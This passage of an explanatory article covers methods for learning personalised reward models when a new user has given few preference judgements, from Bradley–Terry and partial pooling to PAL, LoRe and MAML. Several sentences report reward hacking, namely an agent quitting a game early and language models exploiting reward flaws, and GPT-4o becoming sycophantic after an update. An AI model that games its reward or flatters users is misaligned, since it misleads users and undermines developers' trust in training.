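# Learning a reward model for a new user with little or no data

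## Background on reward models and new users

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an AI system's output or behaviour, such as an answer to a question, giving higher scores to what people prefer. Most reward models estimate what people like in general. A user-specific reward model estimates what one person likes, which is difficult when that person has given few judgements or none.

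Engineers learn a reward function because they can seldom write one by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of scoring a household robot's work, and lists cases where hand-written formulas misfired, including an agent that left a game early to avoid losing points. That agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns more reward, whether or not the reward captures what the designer wanted. Human judgements usually match the designer's aim better, although the survey also notes the concern that an agent may learn to exploit mistakes in them. Two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011. The approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard stage in training chatbots around 2022.

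### Training on pairwise comparisons

The raw material is the pairwise comparison: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. To get from picks to scores, developers assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

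P(first preferred) = sigmoid(reward of first − reward of second), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one response has a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the first response a 73% chance of being picked. Training then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

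This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons can't determine their absolute level. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. For each pair, the model predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scored answer is preferred, but the losing answer with 100 points need not be better than the winning answer with 1. The formula also treats all raters as equally consistent. A common extension multiplies the difference by a rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a rater picks the option they value more.

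*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward model scores by stage. At run time, a system can generate several answers and deliver the one that scores highest. When developers build training data, they can keep the high-scoring examples and discard the rest. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because a language model trained this way will find and exploit flaws in the reward.

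The choice of reward signal can noticeably change a model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using training that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

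A reward model for one person can steer outputs without retraining the language model. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each, fitted a personal reward to each volunteer's answers and used it to adapt GPT-4o's responses. On 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

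### Three types of user and one pooled model

A small invented population illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that chatbot responses differ only in thoroughness and warmth, and that a person's reward is a weighted sum of the two. Half of all users are type A, with weights (2, 0), so they want thorough answers and are indifferent to warmth. Another 30% are type B, with weights (−1, 1), so they dislike thorough answers and like warm ones. The remaining 20% are type C, with weights (0, 2).

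A company can ask a user two questions. Question 1 offers a plain response and one that is one unit more thorough, and question 2 offers a plain response and one that is one unit warmer. For type A, the reward difference on question 1 is 2, so its entry is sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88. The other entries are computed the same way.

| Type | Share | Weights (thoroughness, warmth) | Picks the more thorough response (question 1) | Picks the warmer response (question 2) |
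|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (2, 0) | 88% | 50% |
| B | 30% | (−1, 1) | 27% | 73% |
| C | 20% | (0, 2) | 50% | 88% |
| Whole population | 100% | | 62% | 65% |

A pooled model is one reward model fitted to everyone's answers as if they came from one person. The weights that reproduce the bottom row are 0.49 for thoroughness and 0.60 for warmth. Because the thoroughness weight is positive, the pooled model recommends the thorough answer to everyone. This is wrong for type B users, who would choose the plain response 73% of the time. More data of the same kind would make the 0.49 estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

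*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as a game. A player picks one of two responses, and then a random user judges the pick. On question 1, the player's best strategy is to pick the thorough response every time, which wins 62% of rounds. If the player learns the user's type before picking, the win rate rises to 76%. On question 2, knowing the type doesn't help, because no type dislikes warmth. Pooling lowers the win rate on questions where people disagree about which response is better.

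Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets of comparisons. Annotators disagreed about the better response, by more than a slight preference, in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. When the researchers coded samples of these pairs by hand, verbosity was the most frequent cause, at 38% and 44%. Factual errors and broken outputs accounted for 14% and 24%. So most of the disagreement came from taste and vague prompts, and people like type B are easy to find.

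Zhang and colleagues found that their pooled Bradley–Terry models separated the responses in contested pairs about as sharply as in pairs that annotators agreed on, even when the training data kept every individual vote. A wide gap in score is therefore no sign that a particular user will agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the standard argument for expecting nearly equal scores in contested pairs: if one user prefers a formal response and another a casual one, the conflicting votes cancel.

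Fitting one reward model to many real people lowers accuracy by an estimated zero to a few percentage points. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, first simulated users with opposed tastes. A single set of weights for everybody predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. But in PRISM and Community Alignment, two large datasets of real people's comparisons, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did. Tastes in those datasets may differ little, or the method may have missed the differences. To test the method, they added an artificial personal preference to PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would thus have detected a strong individual preference, but it might have missed a faint one.

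Xu and colleagues did find that personalisation improved predictions for real users absent from training. On Reddit summaries, a pooled model predicted 64.3% of choices correctly and their personalised model 70.1%; on chatbot conversations, the figures were 78.1% and 81.0%. Their model also learned from a pool of extra, unlabelled responses. Three other personalised methods used the same features but only the labelled comparisons, and on the chatbot data their accuracy was within a percentage point of the pooled model's. A pooled model can therefore be hard to beat on average even when it predicts a type B user's choices badly.

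### Fitting a model to one person alone

The opposite approach is a per-user model, which learns only from one person's answers. Suppose a type B user answers question 1 once. There is a 27% chance that this user picks the thorough response, and a model fitted to that answer alone will give thoroughness an infinite positive weight, because every increase in the weight makes the recorded choice more probable. With three answers to questions of the same kind, there is still an 18% chance that most of them point the wrong way, and a 41% chance that all three agree, which again drives the weight to plus or minus infinity. The three answers also provide no information about the user's preference for warmth.

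Developers can keep the weights from growing without limit by penalising large ones. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which amounts to guessing that the user cares about neither quality, but everyone in this population cares about at least one.

The problem is much larger with real reward models. The one that Eldagla and colleagues built on represents each response by 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear model for one user would have 4,096 weights to set, perhaps from five answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a baseline with a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match a model that shared structure across users. Barreto and colleagues gave several methods ten answers from each simulated user. Neural networks with several adjustable layers did poorly, probably because ten examples are too few to set so many parameters. A model that fitted just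 32 weights per user on top of shared features predicted around 70% of choices.

Even a small personal adjustment can make a reward model less accurate. Eldagla and colleagues kept the population's weights fixed and learned only how a new user's weights differed from them. With five answers, the adjusted weights were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the population's weights alone. With more answers, they matched the population's accuracy but did not exceed it.

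Few users answer enough questions for a reward model to be learned from their data alone. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. On *3D Arena* (2025), a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, the median user cast eight votes. These users volunteered to vote, and ordinary customers may well give fewer answers. Most methods that work use both the person's answers and data from other users. The basic technique is partial pooling, which estimates a person's weights as a compromise between that person's answers and the population's average.

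### Three kinds of cold start

In a cold start, a system must make predictions for a user, or for a user on a new kind of task, before it has enough of that user's data to fit a model. Cold starts come in three forms, which need different remedies.

With no data from a new user, the prediction depends entirely on a prior, the probability distribution over the user's reward before they have answered anything. In the example, the prior is the list of types with their shares. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a prior that a language model helped construct beat an uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the dataset, before the test users had made any choices.

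Designers can update a reward model with a few answers from a new user, and can choose which questions to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as the central problem, because people care about only a few of the many possible things, rarely volunteer them, and will answer only a limited number of questions. Researchers who study adaptation from a few answers split each new user's answers into a support set, used to adapt the model, and a query set, used to test it.

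A known user can still be a cold start on a new task, even after giving hundreds of answers. Someone who has always rejected exhaustive replies about recipes may want every detail about a lease. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the same person may want different responses when idly exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. *CUPID* (2025) is a benchmark built around such users, whose preferences change with the context and emerge only through their feedback in past conversations. The language models tested often failed to recognise which earlier conversations were relevant to the new request. The danger is that a long record can make a reward model overconfident about what the user wants on a new task.

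### Population, user, task and session

These cases suggest a reward with nested parts. The population model describes what people share. In the example, the average weights are (0.7, 0.7), so people on average favor both thoroughness and warmth. The user model describes how one person differs from that average. Type B, for example, is 1.7 below it on thoroughness and 0.3 above it on warmth. The task model describes how the person's preferences change with the kind of request, as with the lease. The session model describes changes from one sitting to the next, such as wanting short answers on a busy morning.

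Researchers have developed parts of this scheme separately. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes preferences that all users share from those that depend on the individual, the application and the moment. For image generation, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) represents each user's weights as a shared vector plus a personal deviation, which helps most when each user has compared only a few pairs. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps long-term and short-term records of each user's preferences and adds them together.

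The session level is the hardest to measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Random variation in their choices could explain the other 32% without any change in taste. A person with fixed tastes who picked their favoured response 80% of the time on each occasion would also agree with their earlier choices 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

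## Modelling how preferences vary across a population

The population and user levels of a reward together give the prior for a new user. The mathematical form of this prior matters most when a user has given few answers. Most designers use a bell curve over user weights, a list of user types, a space in which each user is a point, or a weighted sum of shared reward functions.

### A Gaussian over user weights

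In the simplest form, each user's weights w come from a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ:

w ~ Normal(m, Σ)

The mean holds the average person's weights. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight across users, and the other entries show which preferences go together. For the invented population of types A, B and C, the mean is (0.7, 0.7), the variances are 1.81 for thoroughness and 0.61 for warmth, and the covariance is −0.79, because people who care less about thoroughness tend to like warmth more. An answer about one quality therefore also shifts the estimate for the other. If an answer about thoroughness lowers its estimated weight by 1, the estimated warmth weight rises by 0.79 / 1.81 ≈ 0.44.

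Partial pooling follows from this prior. Take a single weight, and let t be its variance between users. Treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the user's weight. The average of n answers then has a sampling variance V, equal to the noise variance of one answer divided by n. Now combine that average with the population mean:

estimate = a × (user's average) + (1 − a) × (population mean)

Sampling error in the user's average adds a²V to the expected squared error, and the gap between this user and the average person adds (1 − a)²t. The total is smallest where its slope, 2aV − 2(1 − a)t, equals zero, so the best weight on the user's own data is

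a = t / (t + V)

With t = 1 and a noise variance of 4 for each answer, the numbers are:

| Answers | Sampling variance V | Weight on the user's own data | Error using only the user's average | Error using only the population mean | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |

After one answer, relying only on the user's own data gives four times the error of ignoring that data. After four answers, the two approaches have equal error, and combining them halves it.

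A noise variance of 4 is realistic for pairwise comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two responses that differ by one unit of a quality is most informative when the user is equally likely to pick either. Even then, it gives only about as much information as one measurement with a variance of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4.

With real choices there is no exact formula for a. Software instead searches for the weights that maximise

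log-probability of the user's answers − ½ (w − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − m)

The second term grows as w moves away from m, the average person's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues set m to zero, which turns this term into a penalty on large weights.

Developers can estimate t from the training data. The variance of users' averages is about t + V, so subtracting V leaves t. If t is small, a user's own data gets little weight. With t = 0.1 and four answers, for example, the weight is only 0.09. A small t may be why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in PRISM.

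This idea predates chatbots and is used in market research, where hierarchical Bayesian conjoint analysis combines a few of a shopper's choices with many choices by others to estimate how much that shopper values features such as price or brand. Multitask inverse reinforcement learning uses a shared prior to infer several related reward functions from demonstrated behaviour. The same calculation can stabilise estimates of how raters use a rating scale.

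A Gaussian fits badly when people fall into groups. Its density is highest at (0.7, 0.7), but nobody in the invented population has those weights. Type B users have a thoroughness weight of −1, and after four answers their average estimate would be about −0.4. The model would then predict a 60% chance that they prefer the plain response, when the true chance is 73%. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with the number of features. For a linear reward model on 4,096 features, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so a full Gaussian is practical only over a short vector.

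### A mixture of user types

A mixture prior replaces the bell curve with a list of K types. Type k has its own reward and makes up a share ρₖ of the population. Once a user has answered some questions, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type:

P(type k | answers) = ρₖLₖ / (ρ₁L₁ + … + ρ_K L_K)

Here Lₖ is the probability that a type k user would give those answers. Suppose a new user in the invented population turns down the thorough response on question 1. The probability that the user is type A falls from 50% to 16%, while type B rises from 30% to 58% and type C from 20% to 26%. The predicted chance that this user picks the warmer response on question 2 rises from 65% to 73%, although the user has not yet answered any question about warmth.

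Developers must usually find the types from the data. The standard method is expectation–maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between working out which type each user probably belongs to and refitting each type's reward to its users.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREC, a two-stage method that uses a version of EM to learn rewards for robots. Makers of devices such as powered exoskeletons must validate their software for regulators, so a few control policies are much easier to deploy than one for every user.

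PREC first trains an encoder, a neural network that turns a robot's state and action into 128 numbers. The encoder learns to predict how the state will change in the next step, using everyone's trajectories (recordings of states and actions). This stage does not use the users' judgements, so mistakes in them cannot distort the encoder.

The researchers then freeze the encoder and give each cluster of users a decoder, a small network that turns the 128 numbers into a reward. Each user marks a separate set of short clips as good or bad. A clip's score is its average reward per step, and the sigmoid of that score is the probability that a user in the cluster marks the clip as good. In each round of EM, PREC assigns every user to the cluster that best explains their labels, then retrains the decoders. After training, each decoder supplies the reward for one control policy.

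A decoder trained only on a cluster of two or three users could overfit their few labels, so PREC also trains each decoder on the labels of users outside its cluster, at a weight of 0.05. As in partial pooling, groups with less data of their own rely more on data from others. In a population of 30, a cluster of three gets 3 units of weight from its members and 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 from outsiders, so outsiders supply 31% of the total. For a cluster of 15, they supply 5%.

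Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots, with 30 scripted users each. A script weighted three qualities, such as stability and energy use, and marked a clip as good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. The researchers measured cluster quality with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated. With 50 labels per user and two clusters, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five clusters, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27. The alternatives estimated each user's tastes separately and then grouped the estimates, which works poorly when each user has few labels.

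The resulting policies also suited users better when labels were scarce. With accurate labels, PREC with three or five clusters gave higher average satisfaction than either one shared policy or one policy per user, and it did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. On one robot, clustering was clearly better with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500 labels a separate policy for each user gave the highest average satisfaction.

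These results come from scripted users with simple, fixed preferences, and the researchers scored the policies on the same 30 users who supplied the training labels. They did not test using Bayes' rule to assign a new user to a cluster, which would be a natural next step.

Mixtures also poorly describe people who fall between types. In the invented population, a user with weights (1.5, 0.5) is closest to type A. As this user answers more questions, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to type A approaches 1, and the model wrongly predicts that the user is indifferent to warmth.

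### Points in a shared space

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal point model, in which options and people share one space and each person prefers the option nearer to their own ideal. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, applied the model to language and image generators. If user i has the ideal point aᵢ, then

P(first preferred) = h(distance²(second, aᵢ) − distance²(first, aᵢ))

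where h is a function, such as the sigmoid, that turns a larger difference into a higher probability. This form suits preferences for a moderate amount of something. Someone who wants answers of about 200 words will dislike both 20 words and 2,000, whereas a single positive or negative weight on length implies that longer is always better or always worse.

PAL uses everyone's comparisons to learn a mapping into a space where distance matches people's judgements. It represents each user's ideal point in that space as a weighted average of K prototype points, so it only has to learn K weights for a new user. Before the user's first answer, the average of the existing users' points can serve as a default. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt.

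Expanding the squares shows how this model relates to a weighted sum. If x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the two responses, the difference in squared distance is

(|x₂|² − |x₁|²) + 2(x₁ − x₂)·aᵢ

The first part is the same for every user, and the second is linear in the user's ideal point. Because the ideal point is a blend of prototypes, the reward is a shared score plus a weighted sum of K functions.

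Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the later conference paper *PAL*, analysed how much data the method needs when the mapping is linear. With enough users to learn the shared part, the number of answers needed from each user grows with K rather than with the number of features. The number of users required is on the order of the number of features squared, or about 17 million for 4,096 features, so the result is better read as showing the direction of the effect than as an estimate of how much data to collect. The paper also notes that PAL cannot represent a new user whose ideal lies outside the region that the prototypes enclose. For example, if the prototypes' ideal lengths are 100 and 300 words, no blend of them gives an ideal of 500.

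PAL does well when researchers build disagreement into the data. The 2025 paper tested it on a version of Reddit TLDR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, in which a majority of simulated users always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With ten answers from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices, compared with 55.4% for an unpersonalised baseline. In an image test where one invented group preferred red tones and another blue, PAL's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single shared model.

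Using more prototypes did not improve results on the choices that real workers made in Reddit TLDR. In the 2024 preprint, models with one, five and ten prototypes all scored about 59% on both familiar and new workers. Either the workers' tastes hardly differed, or the model's small text encoder did not capture the differences.

### A weighted sum of base reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, dispensed with distances and modelled each person's reward directly as a weighted sum of B base reward functions:

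rᵢ(prompt, response) = wᵢ₁R₁(prompt, response) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(prompt, response)

As in PAL, the weights are never negative and sum to one. If the three base functions are the rewards of types A, B and C, then a person with weights (1, 1) for thoroughness and warmth is half type A and half type C.

LoRe learns the base functions and the training users' weights together, by minimising

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵢ·[R(chosen) − R(rejected)]))

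where the inner sum runs over user i's nᵢ comparisons. Dividing by nᵢ stops the most prolific raters from dominating the base functions. For a new user, LoRe keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights. In the experiments, each base function was a linear function of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, and the researchers used validation data to choose between 2 and 50 base functions.

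Methods that use a shared representation assume that a modest number of functions spans everyone's tastes. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* describes an alternative that instead looks for common structure in the parameters of the personal reward models.

LoRe limits which preferences a user can have but treats all combinations of weights as equally likely. After only one answer, the best fit therefore puts all the weight on the base function that most favours the chosen response. If types A, B and C are the base functions, a user who turns down one thorough response is modelled as purely type B, although Bayes' rule gave type B a probability of only 58%. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum but learns a starting point for the weights from other users.

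The limits on the blending weights cause a second problem. A user with preference weights (−2, 2) has the same tastes as type B and chooses more consistently, but no blend of A, B and C produces those preference weights. Shenfeld and colleagues allow any blending weights, which avoids this problem, but they then need a penalty to control extreme values.

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, PAL and variational preference learning (VPL). VPL, a 2024 method, uses a neural network to summarise a user's answers as a Gaussian over a hidden vector. The table gives the percentage of new users' held-out choices that each method predicted correctly. PersonalLLM is a dataset for simulating users.

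| Data | New users | Answers from each new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse simulated users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 answers per training user | 20 | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 answers per training user | 20 | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

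LoRe came first every time, but the margins probably overstate the value of personal weights. The preferences of PersonalLLM users are weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. On Reddit TLDR, the pooled model fitted 4,096 weights to 2,000 comparisons. With 3,000 comparisons it gained 4.3 points, and LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4.

The ten-point gain on PRISM is the hardest to interpret. Four answers can reveal only a little about one person, and the pooled model had only about 2,500 training comparisons, so LoRe may have gained partly by learning better shared functions. Giving each user another user's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would separate this effect from the benefit of personalization, but Bose and colleagues did not report that test.

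### Why the factors are not unique

A model that learns both user weights and base functions cannot determine either one uniquely. Put the users' weights in a matrix Λ, with a column for each user, and the base functions' score differences in a matrix Φ, with a column for each pair of responses. The product ΛᵀΦ then holds every user's reward difference on every pair. As Shenfeld and colleagues point out, for any invertible matrix R,

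ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

The new weights and base functions give each user the same reward differences as the original ones, and hence the same probability of every choice. The factors are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine them uniquely.

In the invented population, a developer could replace the base functions thoroughness and warmth with their sum and their difference. Type A's weights would change from (2, 0) to (1, 1), type B's from (−1, 1) to (0, −1) and type C's from (0, 2) to (1, −1), but every prediction would stay the same. A label such as "warmth" on a learned base function is therefore an interpretation, and comparing users' weights from two training runs is meaningless unless the developer first aligns the base functions.

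The scale of the base functions also affects partial pooling. If a developer doubles a base function and halves everyone's weights, the variance between users falls from 1 to 0.25 and the noise variance of one answer falls from 4 to 1. A single answer should still get a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, but a developer who leaves the prior variance at 1 would give it a weight of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Developers therefore need to adjust the prior whenever they change the base functions.

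Regularisation, which penalises large values during training, solves part of the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the user weights or the base functions tended to become very large, which hurt later steps. Penalising the squared user weights made training more consistent. This fixes the scale only if something also limits the base functions, because otherwise halving the weights and doubling the functions always reduces the penalty. It also does not determine the rotation, because applying the same rotation to every user's weight vector leaves the vectors' lengths, and therefore the penalty, unchanged.

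LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out most rotations but does not determine the base functions uniquely. If types A, B and C are the corners of a triangle that contains every user, any larger triangle around it also contains every user, so its corners would work equally well as base functions.

### Rater identifiers and overlapping judgements

To fit any of these priors, developers must know which answers came from the same person. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to adapt to individuals, and its only extra requirement for preference data is an identifier for each rater.

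For example, in the invented population, 62% of answers to question 1 favour the thorough response. The figure would be the same if everyone were identical and had a 62% chance of picking it. The two populations are indistinguishable with only one answer per person. If each person answered two equivalent questions, their answers would match 53% of the time in the identical population and 68% of the time in the mixture of types.

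It also helps if several people judge the same pairs. A rater who often rejects thorough responses may dislike thoroughness, or may have seen thorough responses that were worse in other ways. When two people disagree about the same pair, the difference must come from taste or error. Shenfeld and colleagues initialise the weights and base functions from the strongest patterns in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, which works only if users have judged some of the same pairs. Models that take the text of the responses as input don't strictly need this overlap, because the text links different pairs, but without it they depend on their features to capture every relevant difference.

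Researchers can also measure disagreement directly when different users judge the same pair. In the training data of Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 12,487 such pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of them, or 5.6%. They attribute this to the instructions, which gave raters a rubric for choosing. Raters following a strict rubric apply its criteria instead of their own, so a prior fit to such data will understate how much people's preferences differ.

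With a fixed budget, developers must choose between many users and many answers from each. Suppose they can collect 10,000 answers, with t = 1 and a known noise variance of 4 as before. With 100 users and 100 answers each, the standard error of the estimate of t is about 15%. With 2,500 users and four answers each, it is about 6%. Spreading the budget further does not help, and in practice one answer from each of 10,000 users would make taste and noise impossible to separate. In the theory of the 2025 PAL paper, more users likewise reduce the error in the shared part, while more answers from a new user reduce the error in that person's weights. For evaluation, more answers per person are better, because researchers need some to adapt the model and others to test it.

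### PRISM, Reddit TLDR and simulated users

The two most common public datasets for this work sit at opposite ends of that trade-off. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and gave feedback on the replies. Bose and colleagues kept the 1,286 people with at least six conversations, who averaged seven each. They used half of those conversations as test data, which left fewer than four training examples per person on average. Each participant held their own conversations, so two people would rarely have judged the same pair of replies. Researchers can use PRISM to study how widely tastes vary, but they can learn little from it about any one person.

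The Reddit TLDR dataset has many judgements from few workers. Each record holds a post, two summaries, the worker's choice and the worker's identifier. Bose and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 judgements, which left 40 workers with an average of about 4,000 labelled pairs each. They used 20 to learn the base functions and 20 as new users. Even if a developer knew the 20 training workers' weights exactly, the standard error of an estimate of t would be about a third of t. Bose and colleagues do not report how many pairs had more than one judge.

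The workers were also unusually uniform. According to Chen and colleagues (2024), the researchers who collected the data gave workers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers' own choices. This selection removed some of the variation that a user-specific reward model needs to learn, which may explain why extra prototypes did not improve PAL.

Simulated users can fill some of these gaps, because a developer can have any number of them judge the same pairs of responses. Singh and colleagues wrote 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location, and had a language model choose between responses as each persona would. To get responses that personas would disagree on, they asked for several viewpoints on a question, then for an answer from each viewpoint. They presented each pair in both orders and discarded choices that changed with the order. They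 also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, since a model can only apply what it learns from one user to another if their tastes partly overlap.

A model trained on these personas adapted to real people. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants, who first compared some pairs of responses and then judged answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred the personalised answer to the original model's answer 68% of the time.

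Such data are less useful for estimating the prior itself, because the developers decide how much the personas disagree. The personas are also too consistent. Some early descriptions were vague, and the labelling model chose almost at random on topics they left out, so Singh and colleagues added details until its choices became stable. The average entropy of the choices, a measure of their randomness, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which corresponds to picking the same response about 97% of the time, up from 66%. A persona at 97% would make the same choice both times on 94% of repeated questions, whereas the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so on 68%.

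A developer who estimates noise from such personas will give each real answer too much weight. If the estimated noise variance is 1 when the true value is 4, partial pooling with t = 1 gives a new user's first answer a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2. Simulated users are therefore safer for learning base functions than for setting t and the noise variance, which developers should estimate from repeated answers by real people.

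## Meta-learning a starting point for new users

LoRe learns its base functions from many users but fits each new user's weights from scratch, and its training never tests how well this fitting works with only a few answers. Meta-learning includes the fitting in training. The developer treats each training user as new, adapts the model to a few of their answers, and then updates the shared parts so that the adapted model better predicts the user's other answers.

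### MAML step by step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts a model's weights in whichever direction lowers its prediction error, or loss. For a reward model, the loss is the negative log-probability of the user's recorded choices. One round of training goes as follows:

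1. Draw a few users and split each user's answers into a support set and a query set.
2. For each user, copy the shared starting weights and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the query set.
4. Shift the shared starting weights in the direction that lowers the total query loss, discard the adapted copies and begin again.

A new user needs only step 2, with all of their answers as the support set.

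Suppose the shared weight for thoroughness is 0.7, and a type B user has twice rejected the more thorough response on question 1. One answer goes into the support set and the other into the query set. At the starting weight, the model gives the thorough response a 67% chance of being preferred, so the loss on each answer is 1.10. A gradient step of size 0.8 on the support answer lowers the weight to about 0.17, which reduces the loss on the query answer to 0.78. A lower starting weight would reduce that loss further, so step 4 moves the starting weight down a little, while updates from type A users move it back up.

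The query set is essential. A larger step always lowers the loss on the single support answer, so a developer who judged the model on that answer would choose an enormous step. The loss on the query answers rises when a step overshoots the user's real preference.

Step 4 involves the gradient of a gradient, because the start influences the query loss only through the adaptation. In the example, raising the start by 0.01 raises the adapted weight by about 0.008, and MAML has to include that factor of 0.8 in the gradient. In a neural network, this requires an extra backward pass through the model. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that needs less computation because it omits this pass. In the example, this would replace the 0.8 with 1.

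### Gradient steps as partial pooling

A few gradient steps from a shared start do almost the same thing as partial pooling. Take a single weight w, and let u be the value that best fits one user's support answers. Suppose the loss is quadratic, (h/2)(w − u)², where the curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of u. The gradient is then h(w − u), and one step of size s from the start w₀ gives

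w₁ − u = (w₀ − u) − s·h(w₀ − u) = (1 − s·h)(w₀ − u)

Every step multiplies the remaining gap by the same factor. After k steps,

w_k = f·u + (1 − f)·w₀, where f = 1 − (1 − s·h)^k

This is the partial pooling formula, with the starting point in place of the population mean and f as the weight on the user's own data. If s·h = 0.2, one step moves the model's weight 0.2 of the way to the user's optimum, three steps move it 0.49 of the way, and ten steps move it 0.89 of the way.

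Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that the match is exact for any linear model with squared error. There, k gradient steps produce the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on the start. For a single weight, the variance of that prior is

t = (1/h) × [(1 − s·h)^(−k) − 1]

When the loss is a negative log-probability, 1/h is the sampling variance V of the user's own estimate. Taking one step with s·h = 0.2 is therefore equivalent to assuming that t is a quarter of V, and taking three is equivalent to assuming that the two are about equal. A developer who chooses the number and size of steps to minimize query loss is estimating how much users differ, without writing down a prior.

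The same arithmetic shows when a fixed number of steps fails. In the earlier example, t = 1 and the noise variance is 4 per answer. If the loss is averaged over the support answers, its curvature is 1/4 regardless of their number, so a step size of 0.8 gives s·h = 0.2.

| Answers | Correct weight on the user's own data | Weight after one step | Steps that come closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
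| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
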